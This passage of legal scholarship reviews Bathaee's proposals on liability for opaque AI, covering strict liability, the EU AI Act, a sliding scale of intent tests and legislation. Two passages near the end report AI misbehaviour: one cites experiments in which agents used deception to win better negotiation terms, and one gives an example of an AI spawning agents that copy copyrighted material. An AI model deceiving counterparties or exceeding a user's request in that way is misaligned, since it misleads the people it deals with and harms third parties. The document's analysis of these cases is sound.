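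Abraham and Sharkey's reply works for negligence and defective products, but it does not apply to Bathaee's main examples, such as securities fraud, which requires scienter and reliance regardless of the outcome.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a claimant would still have to show that the AI caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Bathaee accepts strict liability for the most dangerous uses of AI but rejects it as a general rule. He argues that developers who cannot predict harm cannot take precautions or insure against it, and that small companies would stay out of the market because only large ones could risk ruinous liability.

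The argument about precautions overlooks that developers can also choose how much to use the AI. Suppose a trading program earns its owner $1 million a year and costs other people an average of $1.5 million, even though the owner has taken every precaution a court would demand. Under negligence, the owner pays nothing and keeps the program running. Under strict liability, the owner loses $500,000 a year on average and has a reason to trade less or switch the program off. The economist Steven Shavell set out this argument in 1980, and O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, notes that strict liability gives people a strong incentive to abstain from dangerous activities or reduce their risks. Bathaee's premise strengthens the argument, because if developers cannot make an AI safer, using it less is the main way left to reduce the harm.

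Strict liability can also deter useful activity. If the same program saved other traders $2 million a year, switching it off would cause a net loss. Ramakrishnan raises this objection for foundation models, whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice uses the lessons to rob a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for every such theft would discourage it from offering a useful teaching tool.

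Bathaee asks for more than insurers need, because they can price coverage without explaining individual accidents. Suppose 10,000 businesses each use one delivery robot, and the robots cause 20 accidents a year at $50,000 each. The insurer can cover the claims by charging each business $100 a year, plus a share of its own costs. But this works only if there is some history of claims and the accidents are mostly independent. If all the robots run the same model and a bad update makes each of them cause one accident on the same day, the claims total $500 million.

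Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) defends no-fault liability for physical injuries from AI, arguing that companies are best placed to reduce them, that consumers have little incentive to avoid risky products and that the remaining risk is insurable. It treats financial advice differently, because a market fall hits everyone at once and an AI adviser cannot control it. This gives some support to Bathaee's case against strict liability, which matters because so many of the article's examples are financial. But it would not exempt the owner of a program that manipulates prices, because the owner can restrict what the program does.

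Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and cyber insurance, which also started small, is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. Cyber insurance is an encouraging precedent because a single cyberattack can also hit many policyholders at once, but their view of AI insurance is still a prediction.

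Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, makes a different objection to strict liability, which may be better than Bathaee's. Many people already have insurance that covers their injuries. Strict liability would add a second layer of coverage, and Geistfeld argues that the people it is meant to protect could lose more through higher insurance costs than they would gain in safety.

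A small company that closes because it cannot pay for the damage it does is not obviously a loss to competition. If it stays in business without paying, somebody else bears the cost, as Rebecca Crootof points out in a review for Jotwell. Strict liability does create an unfair barrier to entry if insurers charge a new company more than its true risk warrants because it has no track record. But negligence also creates a barrier, since a small defendant may have to hire experts to argue about what reasonable care required.

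In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) proposes strict liability for AI as a temporary rule. American lawmakers once classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity and made operators pay for crashes regardless of fault, then relaxed the rule as aviation became safer and more common. Choi would likewise later move AI to ordinary negligence or, where experts disagree about good practice, to a professional standard like the one for doctors. Crootof also supports strict liability in the near term, and Lior expects a similar progression. Choi's case for starting with strict liability depends partly on AI not yet being an essential service, which was more plausible in 2024 than it is now.

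All these arguments are about costs and incentives. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, makes a moral argument for strict liability. It argues that handing the care people owe one another over to a machine is wrong in itself, even when doing so is efficient and low-risk. Bathaee's objections do not answer that argument, though it will persuade only people who think that using a careful machine wrongs the people it serves.

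### Transparency rules

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also give leading AI companies a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, and concludes that regulators need to make sure this work happens. Bathaee accepts that regulation may have a role, including rules about care in design, but opposes any legal minimum for AI transparency. Better AI may be more complex and therefore harder to understand, so a minimum could amount to a ban on improvement. It could also force developers to choose a smaller network that performs worse, in effect letting regulators design the product. Large companies could also afford the compliance costs more easily than new ones.

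The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly avoids the kind of rule Bathaee argued against. For systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, the developer must document the design, data and testing, and keep those records for ten years. The system must log events automatically, and the companies involved must keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements neither oblige anyone to explain a neural network nor limit its size. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for most of these uses.

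Two other provisions are closer to the kind of rule Bathaee argues against. One requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it properly. The other lets people significantly affected by certain decisions ask that organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might satisfy the second provision by naming the missed payment that led to a refusal, without describing the model's calculations. But both provisions are vague, and a strict reading could push developers towards simpler models.

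American lending rules suggest how that might work. Lenders that refuse credit must give the specific principal reasons, and in 2022 the consumer finance regulator said that a model's opacity did not excuse them from doing so. O'Shaughnessy finds that these requirements may lead lenders to favour more interpretable models for key decisions, and that they have created a market for software that can produce the reasons. Bathaee was therefore right that such rules influence design, but they have not stopped lenders from using algorithms.

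The objection about cost is stronger, because somebody has to write and check the documentation. The Act lets small companies use a simplified form, which lowers the cost but doesn't eliminate it.

The records required by the Act are useful for proving causation, but incomplete. Logs may record what the AI received and did, but in many cases a company could lawfully delete them after six months, well before a victim sues. Documentation may show that the developer knew about a fault. The investor's expert would need a working copy of the model, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to keep one for each version. Requiring this would add storage and security costs, but would not restrict what kind of model developers build.

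## The proposed sliding scale and the alternatives to it

Bathaee would keep the existing tests of intent and causation but relax them when people supervise an AI less or understand it less. The scale has four cells, shown here in simplified wording.

| | Transparent AI | Black-box AI |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The usual tests of intent and causation apply | Using the AI without understanding it is relevant to intent and foreseeability |
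| **Less supervision** | Looser tests; the owner is liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the AI | Broad liability; the owner bears the risks of the AI's opacity |

For autonomous AI, negligence would be enough where the law now requires specific intent. A trading program's owner could be liable for market manipulation if they were careless. Someone who thinks a government's AI discriminates could obtain discovery by showing that officials were careless in training, testing or deploying it. Congress could not rewrite the constitutional test for discrimination, because the intent requirement comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, but it could create a separate claim by statute.

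When a defendant needs a good reason for its conduct, as a monopolist might, using a black box would count as initial evidence that it had none, and the defendant would have to prove otherwise. Proximate cause would depend on whether people could expect such harm from deploying an AI that nobody understands, not on whether anyone could have predicted what this particular AI did.

Bathaee models his proposal on agency law, which deals with people who act on someone else's behalf. In an example he takes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, a customer who falls ill from bad wine sold by a tavern's server can sue the owner, because the owner had in effect given a general order to sell wine. Employers today are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. They can also be liable for their own carelessness,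 for instance if they hire a delivery driver without checking for a licence.

Bathaee would apply this second kind of liability, the negligent principal standard, to most autonomous AI, and vicarious liability to AI in dangerous settings, such as medical procedures and highly interconnected markets. But ordinary vicarious liability requires the employee to have done something wrong. If a careful driver hits a cyclist who swerves into the road, the employer normally owes nothing. A program has no state of mind and cannot be careless in the way a driver can, so a court would have no obvious way to tell whether the harm it caused was wrongful or accidental. Bathaee accepts that vicarious liability for an AI would in practice be strict liability.

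### The trading program in each cell

The profit-seeking program that placed phantom orders and retweeted news shows what the scale would change. Suppose its strategy is readable and a trader approves it in advance, including the phantom orders. That trader intends to spoof, so the ordinary intent test works as it did against Coscia.

If a program's strategy is opaque but a trader monitors its orders, a court would ask whether the trader was justified in relying on the program. That reliance becomes hard to justify once the logs are full of phantom orders, and continuing to run the program is then evidence of intent or willful blindness.

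If the strategy is readable but the program runs overnight unsupervised, the investors no longer have to prove that anyone meant to spoof. They can win by showing that a reasonable owner would have read the strategy first or limited how often the program could cancel orders.

If the program is both opaque and unsupervised, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to switch it on. If it wasn't, the owner is liable for the effects of the phantom orders, even if they neither intended nor foresaw them. For the retweets, Bathaee would ask whether it was reasonable to let the program post.

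The scale's main attraction is that it discourages owners from staying ignorant about their programs. An owner who knows little about a program currently has a defence to claims that require intent. Under the scale, that ignorance would usually weaken the owner's position. Deleting the version that ran on the day in question would usually weaken it too, because nobody could then test that version.

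### Where the proposal is inconsistent

Bathaee describes the four cells differently in the table and the text. In the table, the two cells for less supervised AI differ in whether the AI is transparent, but in the text they differ in whether anyone supervises it. Under the text's version, the negligent principal standard applies to an AI that is "autonomous but supervised", while the only question for an autonomous and unsupervised AI is whether it was reasonable to deploy it.

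Suppose the trading program is a black box that picks its own orders, while an engineer monitors its cancellation rate and can shut it down. According to the text, the owner is liable only for a lack of care in matters such as design, testing or monitoring, but according to the table, the owner arguably bears all the risks of the program's opacity. The difference matters because it is natural to run such a program under an engineer's supervision.

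Bathaee's discussion of agency law suggests a way to reconcile the two versions. Bathaee applies negligence to black boxes too, except in dangerous settings, and says that deploying one without understanding it may be enough to show carelessness. If opacity is only evidence of carelessness, good monitoring can outweigh it.

The exception for dangerous settings is harder to limit. The stock market is highly interconnected, so the trading program seems to belong under strict liability, yet Bathaee also says that negligence should replace intent in manipulation claims. The exception also conflicts with his reason for rejecting strict liability as a general rule. He argues that developers cannot guard against or insure harm they cannot predict, but they can't predict it any better in an operating theatre. Bathaee could reasonably reply that the stakes there justify strict liability anyway, but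 he would then be treating the size of the potential harm as decisive and giving up the claim that strict liability makes no sense for unpredictable AI.

The proposal is also in tension with Bathaee's opposition to a legal minimum for transparency, since both increased liability for opaque AI and a legal minimum would push developers towards simpler models. Liability would have a weaker effect, because a developer whose opaque model is much better could accept the extra liability and use it anyway.

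Bathaee also describes the causation test for opaque, autonomous AI as one of "conceivability, not foreseeability". Almost any harm is conceivable, so a court that took this literally would put almost no limit on liability. The preceding sentence in the article gives a usable test, which is whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of deploying such an AI.

Bathaee would place the burden of proof on a bank to justify its AI's appraisals, but says in footnote 158 that shifting the burden on reliance only moves the difficulty to the other party. Taken literally, that objection rules out both shifts, because the bank can't see inside its AI any better than the investor can.

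The two positions are consistent if the burden falls on whoever chose the AI. The bank chose its appraisal program and could have tested it, kept a copy or had people check the results. If it still can't justify the values, it should lose. In the reliance example, the investor chose the AI, and the company that lied about its research had no say in what records the investor kept. This explanation is sensible, though Bathaee does not offer it in the footnote. However, it may let a company that lied escape liability because its victim kept poor records.

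It is also unclear what the bank would have to prove. Bathaee treats the use of a black box as a sign that the bank lacked sufficient justification "apart from the past accuracy of the AI". A bank whose last 10,000 valuations were within 5% of the sale price on average would usually win if accuracy counts as a justification, but hardly any black box could pass if it doesn't. It makes more sense to count accuracy, because a good record on similar houses is a reason to trust an appraisal, whether a person or a machine produced it.

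### Reviewers who cannot catch the errors

Bathaee thinks that AI supervised by people is "unlikely to pose significant problems" for the traditional tests. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that it poses serious problems for negligence. Most AI at the time advised a person who made the final decision. Doctors use such AI because it can detect things they miss, so when it gives a surprising diagnosis, they often cannot tell whether it has done so or made a mistake. A court can ask whether it was reasonable to use the AI at all, but if it was, the doctor is not negligent for missing an error that no doctor could have detected.

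Suppose, for example, that doctors working alone miss 100 out of 1,000 cancers, 40 of them through carelessness. With an AI they miss 60, but only 5 through a doctor's carelessness. Forty fewer patients suffer a missed diagnosis, yet the number who could win a negligence claim falls from 40 to 5.

Transparency helps only some of the time. Selbst describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma sought help sooner and hospitals treated them urgently, but concluding that they needed less care would have been dangerous. The researchers had built the model to be interpretable, so they could see the rule and recognise that it made no medical sense. Selbst argues that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known whether to believe it.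 The usual tests can therefore be hard to apply even when the AI is transparent and its supervisor is conscientious.

Experience may reduce the problem. Staff in Duke University's hospitals developed intuitions about a sepsis-detection tool as they used it, and courts could eventually build that kind of knowledge into the standard of care. But Selbst doubts this will happen without, at a minimum, legislation requiring interpretable and transparent AI, the kind of rule Bathaee opposes.

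A firm could also benefit under the scale by adding a reviewer in name only. Suppose one employee approves 6,000 orders an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. If a court counts this as supervision, a manipulation claim again requires specific intent, which someone who clicks "approve" all day probably lacks. If the firm had let the program run unsupervised, the claim would have required only carelessness.

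A court applying the scale would not have to accept this. Bathaee defines supervision by the degree of human involvement, which is close to zero here, and says that blind reliance on a black box may be evidence of scienter. But to prevent abuse, a court would need to ask whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to reject an order, and how often they did so.

The reviewer may also take the blame. Selbst cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who calls people in this position "liability sponges". After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged its safety driver with criminal negligence, although people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then taking over at short notice.

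### What the rival proposals would have a court decide

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would not use the scale. Where the law requires proof that a person acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, a claimant in an AI case would have to prove only that the people who designed, maintained or used the AI acted unreasonably. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, as it does for trustees and others who owe their clients the highest care, the stricter standard would remain. The investors suing over the trading program would therefore have to show that its owner failed to take reasonable steps against spoofing, whether or not anyone supervised or understood the program.

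Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires a guilty mind largely to protect human liberty. People who could be sued for an honest mistake may keep quiet, but a program does not fear being sued. The company that pays the damages does, and if it is liable for negligence whenever its chatbot says something false about a politician, it may stop the chatbot from discussing politicians at all.

Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a person with an AI. For manipulation, their rule increases the duty. A trader who carelessly places and cancels orders by hand is not a spoofer, but the owner of a program that did the same thing could be liable.

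The law professor Mihailis Diamantis aims for equal treatment instead. According to a summary on the Oxford Law Blogs, vicarious liability doesn't already achieve this. Courts attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, but an algorithm is not an employee and has no state of mind. Companies therefore have an incentive to automate before the technology is ready.

Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* adapts the philosophical thesis that a person's mind can extend to tools that assist thought, such as a calculator. Under this proposal, a court would treat a company as having the state of mind it would have if its employees had behaved as its algorithm did. Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2022) offers a test for when a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for a human employee. The company must have substantial control over the algorithm and benefit substantially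 from it.

For the trading program, a court would ask what it would infer from the order records if a human trader had produced them. The court would not need to open the black box, which is a large advantage over any test that depends on transparency. But people infer intent from conduct because they know how other people behave, and a program may have learned to cancel orders for a reason no trader would have. This difference matters little if the aim is to stop companies from profiting from manipulation, but it matters more if a conviction is supposed to express blame. The control test is also hard to apply when a firm rents its AI, because the provider and the firm each control part of it.

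In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI's observable characteristics. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. A map of who contributed what would then help a court divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was innocent and nobody can sue the agents, so the case would depend on what the AI's design shows about the people behind it.

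Mukherjee and Chang draw on Bathaee's article at least for its account of the problem, citing it on the difficulty of proving foreseeability and causation. Their three substitutes are not equally useful. Lawful trading programs pursue profit too, so pursuing profit is weak evidence that a program's owner meant to spoof. Safety features are better evidence, because someone decided whether to cap cancellations or block the program from posting.

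Gervais and Nay's proposal in *The Phantom Agent* is the most similar to the sliding scale. They list five factors that strengthen the case for treating an AI's conduct as intentional: autonomy, persistence in pursuing a goal, a design that encourages people to rely on it, opacity, and use in a high-risk setting. Courts could also draw adverse inferences when a defendant cannot explain a system it controlled. This resembles Bathaee's treatment of opaque, autonomous AI. Gervais and Nay don't sort the factors into the cells of a table, so they avoid the conflict between Bathaee's table and his text, but they give courts little help when the factors support different conclusions.

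Gervais and Nay also tested AI agents. In 50 trials, they introduced a series of problems into a task, and the agents never drifted from the original goal, even when they gave up. In a separate negotiation experiment, agents used deception to get better terms. Gervais and Nay conclude that deployers who know about such behaviour will find it harder to claim surprise, and that failing to test for it in high-risk settings may support an inference that they knew of the danger. These small, artificial experiments prove little about any particular product. But an AI coding tool designed and ran them with minimal human guidance, which suggests that a firm could afford to run similar tests before release.

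### Legislation

Legislators have proposed simpler rules than the sliding scale. The closest to Bathaee's securities examples was the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which US senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in December 2023. It would have made people who deploy an AI liable for its violations of securities law without proof of scienter, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. In the trading example, investors would still have had to prove the phantom orders, and the program's owner could have cited the program's tests and limits as a defence. The rule resembles the sliding scale's use of negligence for autonomous AI, but it would have applied regardless of how transparent the AI was or how closely people supervised it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

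AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The trading program's owner could not use the program's autonomy as a defense, but investors would still have to prove intent wherever the law already required it.

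The European Union addresses opacity more directly. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A court also presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

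This shifts the burden in the way Bathaee proposed for justifications, and applies it to defects and causation. But it would not help in most of the article's examples, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, and excludes purely financial losses such as those of investors.

A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, would have gone further. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. (Gervais and Nay date this a year too early.) The withdrawal leaves claims for purely financial loss largely to member states' national laws.
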